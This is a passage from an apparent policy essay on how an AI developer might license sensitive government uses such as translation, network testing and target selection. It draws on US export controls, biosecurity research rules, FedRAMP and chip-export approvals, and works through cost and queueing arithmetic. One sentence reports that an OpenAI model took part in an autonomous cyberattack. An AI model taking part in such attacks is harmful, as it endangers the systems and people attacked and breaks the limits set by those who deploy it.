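BIS's timetable needs some changes before a company copies it. A developer could promise a decision within ten working days and stop the clock only while the ministry is answering a question. BIS treats a department that doesn't respond as having no objection, which is fine for a milling machine but risky when the reviewer who hasn't responded is the only person on staff who understands exploits. A missed response should instead send the request to a more senior reviewer. The sales team can supply facts but should have no vote, and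 anybody who overrules a reviewer should have to sign a written reason. For emergencies, the developer needs someone on call who can approve defensive work for 72 hours while the full review continues.

Before BIS denies a licence, it must tell the applicant what would change its mind, and a developer that refuses a request should do the same. Suppose the ministry's list includes a network belonging to a logistics contractor that has not agreed to the test. The developer can approve the ministry's own networks at once, refuse the contractor's, and tell the ministry that a signed letter from the contractor would be enough to add it.

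## Deciding which cases need individual review: dual-use research

Reviewers can examine only the cases that reach them. An exporter knows that a milling machine may need a licence because BIS has given such machines a control code. Most activities have no code, so someone has to decide which ones need individual review. American officials have been trying to do this in biology since 2012. Much ordinary biological research is "dual-use", meaning that scientists do it for good ends but others could use the results to cause harm.

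In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed mice vaccinated against the disease. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) mentions the fear that terrorists could use the same technique to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Most projects like this one are harmless, so a rule for choosing cases has to catch the rare exception without requiring individual review of every mouse vaccine project.

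### Lists of agents and experiments

A 2012 federal policy required agencies that fund research to check their own projects for dangerous work, and a 2014 policy gave similar duties to universities and other institutions. Both used a list of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, and a list of seven experimental effects, such as helping an agent spread or resist treatment. A project needed individual assessment only if it used a listed agent or toxin and was likely to produce a listed effect.

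The researcher had to notice the match and report it to a panel at the same institution, called an institutional review entity. The panel judged whether the work was "dual use research of concern", roughly meaning that somebody could directly misuse the results to cause widespread harm to health, farming or national security. If it was, the panel and the researcher wrote a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. Either the panel or the agency could stop the project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told GAO that it would fund only work the local panel had approved.

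The lists kept the number of cases small. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents, out of the tens of thousands of projects it funds. Agencies reported to the White House, but not to the public, how many of their projects counted as research of concern.

This system would not have flagged the mousepox experiment. Weakening a vaccine was one of the seven effects, but mousepox, which does not infect people, was not one of the 15 agents.

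### The 2017 framework and its four projects

In 2012 two research teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The resulting argument led the US government in 2014 to pause funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH found 21 projects or awards that contained such experiments. The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments.

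The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and did not list specific agents. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It was "enhanced" if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded natural strains, disease surveillance and vaccine production.

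According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an agency considering a project for funding decided whether it fitted the definition and, if it did, referred it to a departmental group of experts. The experts applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Their advice was not binding, so an agency that wanted to fund a project decided both whether the experts would see it and whether to follow their advice.

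By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects. Three went ahead after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Two of the four were influenza projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, so the group had received only two new projects in more than seven years under the framework.

Such a small number could mean that hardly anybody proposes this kind of work, that agencies read the definition narrowly, or that researchers changed their plans to stay outside it. NIH's infectious disease institute let researchers whose proposals needed referral choose between going to the department, removing the risky part, and submitting a new proposal. Removing the risky part would have made the research safer without adding to the count.

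GAO criticised the framework because nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could apply the term differently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. GAO recommended a written standard in January 2023, and HHS had not produced one by December 2025.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, warned that the definition could leave out dangerous work because it required a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent (NSABB, 2023). COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, yet it killed millions because it infected so many. According to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, the board wanted the definition to include any engineered virus that could overwhelm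 the health care system.

### The policy of 2024 and the order that displaced it

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the earlier rules into one policy with two categories. One category still used lists, with many more agents on them. A researcher would identify the project, the institution's panel would assess it, and the funding agency would approve the plan for reducing risk. The other category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and it lowered the threshold to viruses that could cause moderate disease. Researchers and their institutions would have to identify these projects too, but the work could not go ahead until the federal department had reviewed and approved it.

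Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the same office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives an agent new properties that make it more harmful. NIH had to identify such projects before anyone had written the new rules. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, 40 projects were still on hold in 2026, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who study drug resistance sometimes make resistant strains, which probably explains why so many tuberculosis projects looked suspicious. NIH also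 stopped some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

### The rules in late 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The replacement took more than 14 months. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

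The new policy covers any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. It lists seven outcomes, much like the old list of effects, and adds the condition that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Research that aims at one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, cannot receive federal money. Research that "could potentially" produce one needs individual review. The policy thus combines a blanket restriction with something like a specific licence, and which one applies depends on a judgement about probability.

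Researchers must make that judgement in writing before they apply for money, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the project may be dangerous, the researcher and the local panel write an analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the project, they later write a full plan for reducing the risks. The agency checks the researchers' statements for projects that should have been flagged. It sends doubtful cases to a single review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The agency then decides, but it may not fund anything that meets the definition of the banned research.

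Once a project is funded, the local panel checks it at least once a year. A researcher whose work turns out to meet the definition of banned research must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

| Rules | What brings a project in | Who spots it | Who reviews it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | Researcher | Institution's panel | Panel or funding agency |
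| 2017 framework | A likely pandemic pathogen that someone has enhanced | Funding agency | HHS expert group, as advice | Funding agency |
| 2024 policy, due to start in May 2025 | A longer list of agents, or enhanced pandemic potential | Researcher, then institution | Institution's panel, plus the department for pandemic potential | Funding agency or department |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful agent, one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | Researcher, with checks by institution and agency | One review body for the whole government | Funding agency, which must refuse banned work |

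These rules are only partly in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH has its own detailed requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November, and later that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still included the NIH guidance as an item to watch for.

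### Clear lists and broad judgements

A researcher can quickly tell whether a laboratory holds the Ebola virus, and two people checking a freezer against a list will nearly always agree. The list can also be very precise. For example, American rules on possessing dangerous pathogens, which are separate from the funding policies, have listed the Congo Basin strain of mpox but not the milder West African one.

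Officials can list only what they already know about, and listing can also create burdens. When COVID-19 appeared, HHS officials told GAO that adding the virus to the list of controlled pathogens would burden hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during an emergency. The law let them waive those requirements for at most 60 days. In November 2021 HHS listed only certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the older SARS virus, which ordinary hospitals had no reason to hold.

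A trigger based on consequences can cover things that nobody has made yet. The 2026 policy covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which some scientists fear could threaten every living thing. The policy would probably also have covered the mousepox experiment, if the scientists had foreseen the result, because it counts dangerous information as a possible harm to society.

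But people disagree about consequences. GAO interviewed eight experts about research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Under the 2026 policy, such benefits should be weighed against the harm, so a panel's opinion on a disputed scientific question can determine whether it considers a project banned, reviewable or ordinary. A tuberculosis laboratory that makes a drug-resistant strain clearly produces one of the seven outcomes, but it is much less clear whether an escape could cause serious harm to society.

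Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but a scientist studying how a bacterium evades a drug may be years away from any product.

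These complaints are strongest against the ban. A false alarm that leads to review causes some delay and paperwork, which may be acceptable for the sake of a broad definition, but one that leads to a ban ends the project. The advisory board had asked for wider oversight, and the government instead adopted a wide prohibition, which is much stricter. The policy also confusingly allows potentially dangerous research after review but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

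NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's general laboratory safety rules to all biological hazards while cutting the paperwork for low-risk work. A broad definition is less burdensome when most of the projects it covers need only a light check.

### What applicants do when they sort themselves

Under most of these rules, the researcher decides first whether a project needs review. This makes sense because nobody else knows the experiment so well. But the researcher also wants the funding, and may honestly fail to imagine how a stranger could misuse the results. The mousepox team, for example, would have answered in good faith that their project didn't need review.

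Reporting a project under the 2026 policy can mean a three-month wait and possibly a refusal, which discourages researchers from reporting. But a laboratory that fails to report one can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, even if the researcher did not expect the dangerous result, so there is also an incentive to report everything. Careful universities with large legal departments will probably report many harmless projects, while the people most likely to stay silent are those who never considered whether their work should be reported or who are prepared to lie. Reviewers could then be very busy and still miss the most important cases.

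Someone other than the applicant therefore has to check the answers. The funding agency does this before it pays. The government review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that report no danger, but it is not required to audit any.

Who has to self-sort also depends on federal funding. A university that takes federal money for biology must check all of its biological research and report any dangerous privately funded projects once a year. A company that takes no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The government says it will explore rules for privately funded research, but a general ban would need legislation.

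### Sorting requests to an AI developer

The rule an AI developer uses to choose requests for individual review determines how much work its reviewers have. Suppose the developer receives 1,000 requests a year for sensitive uses, ten of them dangerous. A short list of forbidden topics catches six of the ten and also flags 20 harmless requests, so reviewers see 26. A broad question, such as "could this use lead to someone's death?", catches nine but flags 150 harmless ones, so they see 159. If each review takes two days, the list creates 52 days of work and the question creates 318.

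Catching the three extra dangerous requests would justify the 266 days of review if one of them concerned a biological weapon. But the broad question is an improvement only if the developer has enough reviewers. Without new hires, they would have about a third of a day for each file and might approve dangerous requests that they would have stopped with more time.

The developer could also audit the 974 requests that the list did not flag, four of which would be dangerous. Reading a random quarter of them would mean about 240 more files and give about a 68% chance of finding at least one dangerous request. Reading a random twentieth would mean only about 49 files, but the chance would fall to 19%. Small random audits are therefore a poor way to catch dangerous customers, though they can deter false answers and show the developer what its list leaves out. The developer would do better to choose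 most of the files because something in them looks suspicious, such as a vague description or a sudden change in how a customer uses the model.

A sensible form for the defence ministry would begin with factual yes-or-no questions. Will the work involve weapons, target locations, software exploits or the private messages of more than 100 people? If the ministry answered "no" to all of these, it could proceed under a general licence, if one applied, but any "yes" would send the request to a reviewer. The form should then ask, as an open question, what the worst outcome would be if the work succeeded and its results reached an enemy. An honest answer could reveal the problem of shared routers even if the ministry had answered "no" about exploits.

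The developer can also monitor how customers use the model, which a research funder cannot easily do with a laboratory. A classifier like Claude Fable's can flag a conversation regardless of how the customer described the work on the form, which helps catch both mistakes and lies. On a classified network, though, the developer may have only the form to rely on.

In biology, developers may have to do this sorting with little help from the government. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A scientist who asks an AI model to design a virus that infects a new species may therefore need no federal review at that stage, and the developer's filters, or the vetting for a life-sciences programme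 such as Anthropic's, may be the only check before the design exists. The White House has promised a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

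## Approving the customer instead of the use

General and specific licences both permit particular activities. A licensor can instead vet an organisation, or the computer systems it works on, and then allow it a broad range of activities, as AI developers' verification programmes partly do. Two American government programmes did this long before AI companies did. FedRAMP vets cloud services so that federal agencies can put their data on them, and the validated end-user programme let named foreign factories receive controlled goods without individual licences.

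Officials in the export programme examined the buyer, whereas under FedRAMP the government is the buyer and examines the seller's cloud service.

### One security review for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) goes back to a 2011 White House memorandum, according to Young (2024), in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022. The statute, quoted in FedRAMP's *Timeline*, describes a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing the security of cloud services that handle unclassified information. Without such an approach, every agency that wanted the same service would have to repeat the same security tests.

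Suppose a company wants to sell a document-search tool to the Department of Agriculture. On the traditional route, known as Rev5, it first has to meet one of three security baselines. These are for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage, and they contain about 156, 323 and 410 controls respectively. A control might require the company to encrypt stored files or log what its administrators do.

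The company then hires an independent, FedRAMP-recognised assessor to test the controls and write a report. Companies choose and pay their own assessors, much as they do their financial auditors, so an assessor has some reason to keep its client happy.

An official at the Department of Agriculture reads the report, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and signs an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP reviews the file and lists the service in a public marketplace. If the Department of the Interior wants the same tool, its own official can read the same file and sign a second authorisation without ordering new tests. Agencies issued 350 of these reuse authorisations in fiscal year 2025.

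By law, each agency still decides for itself. But FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people mistook an authorisation for "a blanket risk acceptance" covering the whole government. In 2026 FedRAMP renamed it a "certification" to discourage the mistake, and replaced the low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly match the old three.

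The new name may not change much, because an agency that can rely on someone else's review has little reason to repeat it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments for both the first review and later checks.

Those checks continue for as long as the company is certified. Under the 2026 rules it must file quarterly reports, give notice of significant changes, and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A company that fails to do this can lose its certification. Significant changes used to need advance approval, which a software trade association said took four to 12 months. FedRAMP has in effect replaced a specific licence for each change with a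 general licence that has a notice condition.

### The FedRAMP 20x reform

In March 2025 GSA, the buying agency that also runs FedRAMP, announced a new route called FedRAMP 20x. Providers on this route use automated checks to show that their systems meet a list of "Key Security Indicators", instead of describing every control in writing, and they don't need a sponsoring agency. The programme's own figures, mostly from FedRAMP (2025), show how much changed:

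| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified services | Just over 350 in 13 years | 557 by late November 2026, 37 of them through 20x |
| New certifications in a year | Fewer than 50 | 144 in fiscal 2025 |
| FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, sometimes nearly two | Under 30 days by September 2025 |
| Services waiting for that review | Nearly 90 | Backlog cleared by September 2025 |

The new route explains little of the improvement in fiscal 2025, since 131 of that year's 144 certifications came through the old route. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also told reviewers to check that agencies had the information they needed, rather than try to eliminate all risk as earlier reviewers had. The programme therefore became faster partly because its final review became less demanding.

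The 30 days also cover only that last step. A new provider still has to prepare its systems and go through an assessment before the 30 days begin. The whole process used to take a new provider two to three years, if it could find a sponsor at all.

FedRAMP opened 20x beyond its pilots in the summer of 2026. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to earn a full Class C certification on the new route. Nearly 100 other products had started the process. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications on the old route in June 2027.

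There are no good figures for how the reform changed costs. Coalfire, an assessment firm, cites a study that put a provider's average initial cost at $2 million. The adviser Quzara lists yearly upkeep for a service at the moderate level at $100,000 to $140,000, about half of it for the assessor. Both firms sell services to applicants, and neither figure separates the old route from the new. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed making providers and assessors report what they spend, because they deal with each other directly and FedRAMP "has no insight into these costs". FedRAMP dropped the proposal a month later.

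### AI products at the front of the queue

FedRAMP has twice given AI services priority. A 2024 scheme would have let up to twelve services start the normal process early (GSA, 2024). FedRAMP withdrew it in January 2025 after President Trump rescinded a batch of his predecessor's orders.

The second scheme began in August 2025 and covers chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. Under the five conditions in FedRAMP (2025), a service must have business features such as single sign-on, keep what a model learns from a customer's data inside that customer's environment, be on sale through GSA's main purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needs demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the scheme's list. It now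 has a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government has one at Class B. Anthropic has started the process for some of its products.

FedRAMP treats a chatbot as office software, and the conditions are sensible for that kind of purchase, but none of them concerns what the model will help people do.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Department of Defense builds on FedRAMP with its own impact levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is. It has merged Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them.

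| Impact level | Information it covers | What the cloud provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified information | Little beyond FedRAMP's moderate baseline |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled data | Extra Defense Department controls |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
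| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A separate cloud on the department's secret network, with security-cleared staff |

The Defense Information Systems Agency examines the provider and gives it a provisional authorisation at one of these levels. An official in the military organisation that wants the service must then authorise its use, as under FedRAMP. Top Secret systems fall outside the scale and have their own rules.

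A higher level means that the cloud protects secrets better, not that anyone has approved more dangerous work there. Level 6 covers a Secret report on crop yields as well as a Secret list of targets, and the provider passes the same examination for both.

### What the security review leaves out

FedRAMP and impact-level reviews check whether outsiders can break in, whether the provider's staff can read what they shouldn't, and how quickly the provider fixes flaws. Two agencies could use the same certified chatbot based on the same file, one to draft newsletters and the other to rank asylum claims. Other federal rules do cover use. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells agencies to test and assess AI that affects people's rights or safety, but each agency does this itself and can waive some of the steps.

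The reviews also reveal little about the model. Security Boulevard's *FedRAMP* (2025), an industry article, points out that the federal catalogue of controls behind the baselines has no specific protection against model risk. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) notes that one of these models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks before. The service may have been as secure as ever, but the model was new, and its capabilities mattered much more than how well the servers encrypted their files.

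An AI developer that approves a customer could reopen the approval whenever it releases a significantly stronger model, as Anthropic's June 2024 intelligence exception in effect required.

### When the model comes through another company's cloud

An agency often gets a model from a company that didn't make it. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's environment on Amazon's cloud, which had approval at Impact Level 6. Palantir and Amazon had passed the security reviews, and an analyst using Claude might never have dealt with Anthropic, which had written the usage policy.

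Anthropic's policy is written to cover everybody who submits text to Claude, but a company can normally enforce a contract only against somebody who agreed to it. Who agreed depends on how the agency bought the model:

- **The agency accepts the developer's terms itself**, for example when it turns on the model in a cloud company's catalogue. The developer then has a direct agreement with the agency. Even so, federal purchasing rules limit what an official can commit the government to by clicking "I agree".
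- **The agency accepts only the reseller's terms**, and those repeat the developer's restrictions. The reseller can enforce them against the agency. The developer usually has to ask the reseller to act.
- **The reseller never passes the restrictions on.** The agency has broken no promise, and the developer's only complaint is against the reseller.

In the second and third cases, the developer's main threat is to stop supplying the reseller, which could also cut off all the reseller's other customers. A developer will hesitate to do that over one agency's conduct. The reseller has even less reason to act, since the agency pays it and it did not write the rule.

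Technical control can also end up with the reseller. If the model runs on the reseller's servers, the developer may be unable to see a breach or switch off one user. Refusals trained into the model still work there, but a separate filter works only if the reseller keeps it on. A developer that runs its own certified service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Enterprise, deals directly with the customer and can change the safeguards itself.

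Since November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has listed the outside services each product depends on and how the product uses them. This should make it easier for an agency to learn that its document tool sends text to another company's model. The listing deals with security, though, so the agency would still have to read the contracts to find out whose usage policy applies.

### Validated end users

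BIS created the validated end-user programme in 2007 to approve buyers. A committee of officials from several departments reviewed each foreign company and, if satisfied, added it to a published list with the addresses of its facilities and the items it could receive there. Any supplier could then ship those items to those addresses without a licence. Goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons were never eligible. The committee considered whether the company had a record of purely civilian work and would accept inspections, so its review, unlike FedRAMP's, looked at what the customer was likely to do.

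The programme became important to the chip industry after October 2022, when the United States restricted the sale of chipmaking tools to advanced factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, and TSMC of Taiwan all had factories there that depended on American equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the programme so that selected foreign chipmakers could receive most American goods and technology without licences.

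The Trump administration withdrew this approval two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the programme a "loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the terms. The rule removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the list, along with a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. Fortune (2025) reported that officials had told TSMC its Nanjing factory would lose its status too. All these approvals ended on 31 December 2025.

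The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the removal of three entries from the list to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). That would be about 3% of all the applications BIS handles in a year. BIS put the added burden at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, which covers filling in the form but not the weeks of waiting for an answer.

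BIS settled on something between the old approval and 1,000 separate decisions. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that at the end of December BIS gave the two companies annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026. BIS also gave TSMC one for Nanjing. These licences limit quantities. BIS had said it would let the factories keep running but would not license expansion or better technology.

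The companies responded by investing sooner. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, that both were raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, even as their future access to Western tools became less predictable. By October they were upgrading the plants to make more advanced memory chips, and Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. Yearly renewal can encourage companies to invest early, because they do not know what the next year's licence will allow.

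Approving the customer instead of the use also gives each side something to bargain with. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) describes nearly ten meetings since late August between the Commerce Department and Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary. The company wants licences to equip empty space at Dalian, and argues that the extra production would help pay for a planned $45 billion investment in New York. By early November, Commerce had neither granted nor formally refused them, and the two sides were negotiating a separate 2027 licence to keep the existing plant running. One negotiation now covers both jobs in New York and whether tools in Dalian would help China's military, although the two have little to do with each other.

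### What a single review can settle

The main argument for approving customers is that it avoids repeated work. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) quotes Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as saying of the 20x reform that a provider could "do it once [and] deploy it many, many different times". This makes sense for security, because a server's encryption is equally strong whatever its files are used for.

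The purpose of the work changes from one use to the next, so a review of the customer cannot settle it. Suppose an AI developer needs 40 working days to check the defence ministry's network and two days to consider each use, and the ministry proposes 30 uses. Checking the network again for every use would take 1,260 days. Checking it once and then considering each use would take 100 days, a saving of 1,160. Approving the uses without considering them would save only another 60 days.

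Still, a licensor that trusts an organisation can easily stop asking what the organisation is doing, or for whom. The American chip controls also had approved packagers, the firms that assemble and test finished chips. Chipmakers could use a fast track for orders that went through an approved packager, but the packager's approval did not guarantee that the customer was genuine. BIS cut the fast track back sharply in November 2026. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries, according to the article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (이, 2026).

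When agencies reuse an assessor's report on a cloud service, any flaw the assessor missed affects all of them, and few will have looked for it. With separate reviews, one agency's staff might catch a flaw that another's missed.

Withdrawing trust from an organisation also stops uses that were not in dispute. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about two uses of Claude, but the supply-chain designation took Claude out of the department's systems for every use, including translation. An AI developer that cut off the defence ministry over one bad network test would likewise end the ministry's unrelated uses. It would do better to suspend only the permission for network testing, which it can do if it granted each permission separately.

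The developer could approve the ministry's network once and still apply its separate rules for translation, exploits and targets. It would check the network again if a contractor took over running it or the ministry connected it to an ally's network. It would also have to tie each permission to named accounts, because staff who choose targets could otherwise use the translators' access on the shared network.

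## What each form costs and how fast it works

Vetting the ministry's network once avoids repeated security checks, but the developer still has to decide, for each kind of use, whether to write a general licence or review requests one at a time. A general licence takes a lot of work to write and very little to use. Specific licences need less preparation, but every request takes staff time and makes the applicant wait. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many requests the developer expects.

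### The break-even number

Suppose customers want to use a model for some sensitive purpose N times a year. F is one year's share of the cost of writing a general licence, including the time spent consulting experts and answering questions about the text. Each use adds an audit cost, a, averaged over all uses whether or not the developer checks them. It also adds an expected harm, h_G, the chance of damage multiplied by its size. The total for the year is F + N(a + h_G).

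With specific licences, each request costs c to review and follow up. The applicant waits d days, and each day of delay costs v. Review prevents some of the harm and leaves an expected harm of h_S per use, so the total for the year is N(c + dv + h_S). The two totals are equal at the break-even number:

N* = F / [(c + dv + h_S) − (a + h_G)]

The bracket is the amount a general licence saves on each use. A general licence is cheaper than specific licences only above N* uses a year. If the bracket is zero, the developer never recovers the cost of writing the general licence. If it is negative, each use adds to the loss, so no volume of requests can justify a general licence.

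The table applies the formula to the ministry's three requests. All the figures are invented, and a "use" means one translation project, one round of network testing or one targeting operation.

| | Translation | Network search | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the licence (F) | $60,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Audit per use (a) | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm, general licence (h_G) | $200 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
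| Review per use (c) | $2,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Delay per use (d × v) | 10 days at $150 | 10 days at $500 | 10 days at $20,000 |
| Expected harm, specific licence (h_S) | $100 | $4,000 | $300,000 |
| Saving per use (the bracket) | $3,300 | $2,000 | −$465,000 |
| Break-even number (N*) | 19 uses a year | 60 uses a year | None |

Translation passes the test easily if several ministries use the licence, because the test requires only nineteen projects a year. The result would not change much if the harm were twice as large.

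The result for the network search is much less certain. If the expected harm under a general licence were $11,500 instead of $10,000, the break-even number would rise from 60 to 240, and at $12,000 there would be no break-even number. Nobody can estimate the chance that an intruder will misuse such a licence precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The developer would do better to change the licence than to argue about the estimate. If registering each network added $500 to the cost of a use but cut the expected harm to $6,000, the break-even number would fall to 22.

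For target selection, review prevents $700,000 of expected harm per operation and costs $235,000 more than a general licence in staff time and delay. The harm figure assumes a 1% chance of a mistaken attack that does $100 million of damage. Putting a price on people's lives is crude, but leaving them out would treat their deaths as costing nothing. If each day of delay cost more than $66,500, the general licence would save money on each use, and in a war a day could easily cost more than that.

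The formula adds up costs that different people bear. The developer pays for drafting, audits and reviews, the ministry bears the delay, and most of the harm falls on strangers. A developer that counted only its own spending would compare F with c − a. On these figures it would issue a general licence for targeting once it expected six operations a year.

Estimating h_G from past applications is also risky. People who expect a reviewer to turn them down often don't apply, but they may well use a general licence, so its users can be more dangerous than the applicants were.

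### Frequent and similar cases

The legal economist Louis Kaplow made a similar argument about laws in general in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves much of that to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. Rules cost more to write because the lawmaker has to work out the answer beforehand, while standards cost more to apply because every driver and court has to work it out again.

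A detailed rule is therefore worth writing when cases are frequent and similar enough for one answer to fit them. When cases are rare or varied, most of the work of writing a rule would go on situations that never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what that is. A translation licence has this advantage, since a ministry clerk can count pages and private messages but may not know what a developer would consider "responsible".

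With a specific licence, a reviewer decides before the ministry acts, whereas a court applies a standard such as "drive safely" only after the drive. The ministry gets a clear answer but has to wait for it.

Kaplow also separates when the law gets its content from how detailed it is. A general licence can be a single sentence, such as an any-lawful-use clause, while a reviewer of specific requests might work through a forty-page checklist. A developer can have detailed control without reviewing every case, and case-by-case review may still be careless.

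The developer will not know N at first, or how much the cases vary. It could begin by reviewing requests individually for any new use, and record how long each decision takes and which conditions the reviewers add. After twenty translation requests with the same conditions, the reviewers have done most of the drafting for a general licence, which lowers F. If the twentieth request still raises a new question, the use is probably not ready for a general licence.

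### Why waiting times rise so quickly

The table assumed a delay of ten days, but the delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose requests arrive at random and one reviewer decides them in order, at an average rate of ten a week. If the time per decision also varies randomly, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

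With capacity for ten requests a week and eight arriving, the average wait is 1/(10 − 8), or half a week. With 9.5 arriving, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks, so about 19% more requests make the average wait four times as long. At 9.9 a week the average wait is ten weeks, and at ten or more the backlog grows without limit.

A reviewer who can handle ten requests a week and receives eight has a fifth of the week free to catch up after a busy spell. With 9.5 requests, only a twentieth is free, so the backlog from one bad week can take months to clear. The average number of open files rises from four to 19.

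Real delays are a little shorter than this if the decisions all take about the same time. If each took exactly a tenth of a week, the averages would be 0.3 weeks and 1.05 weeks, still more than a threefold rise.

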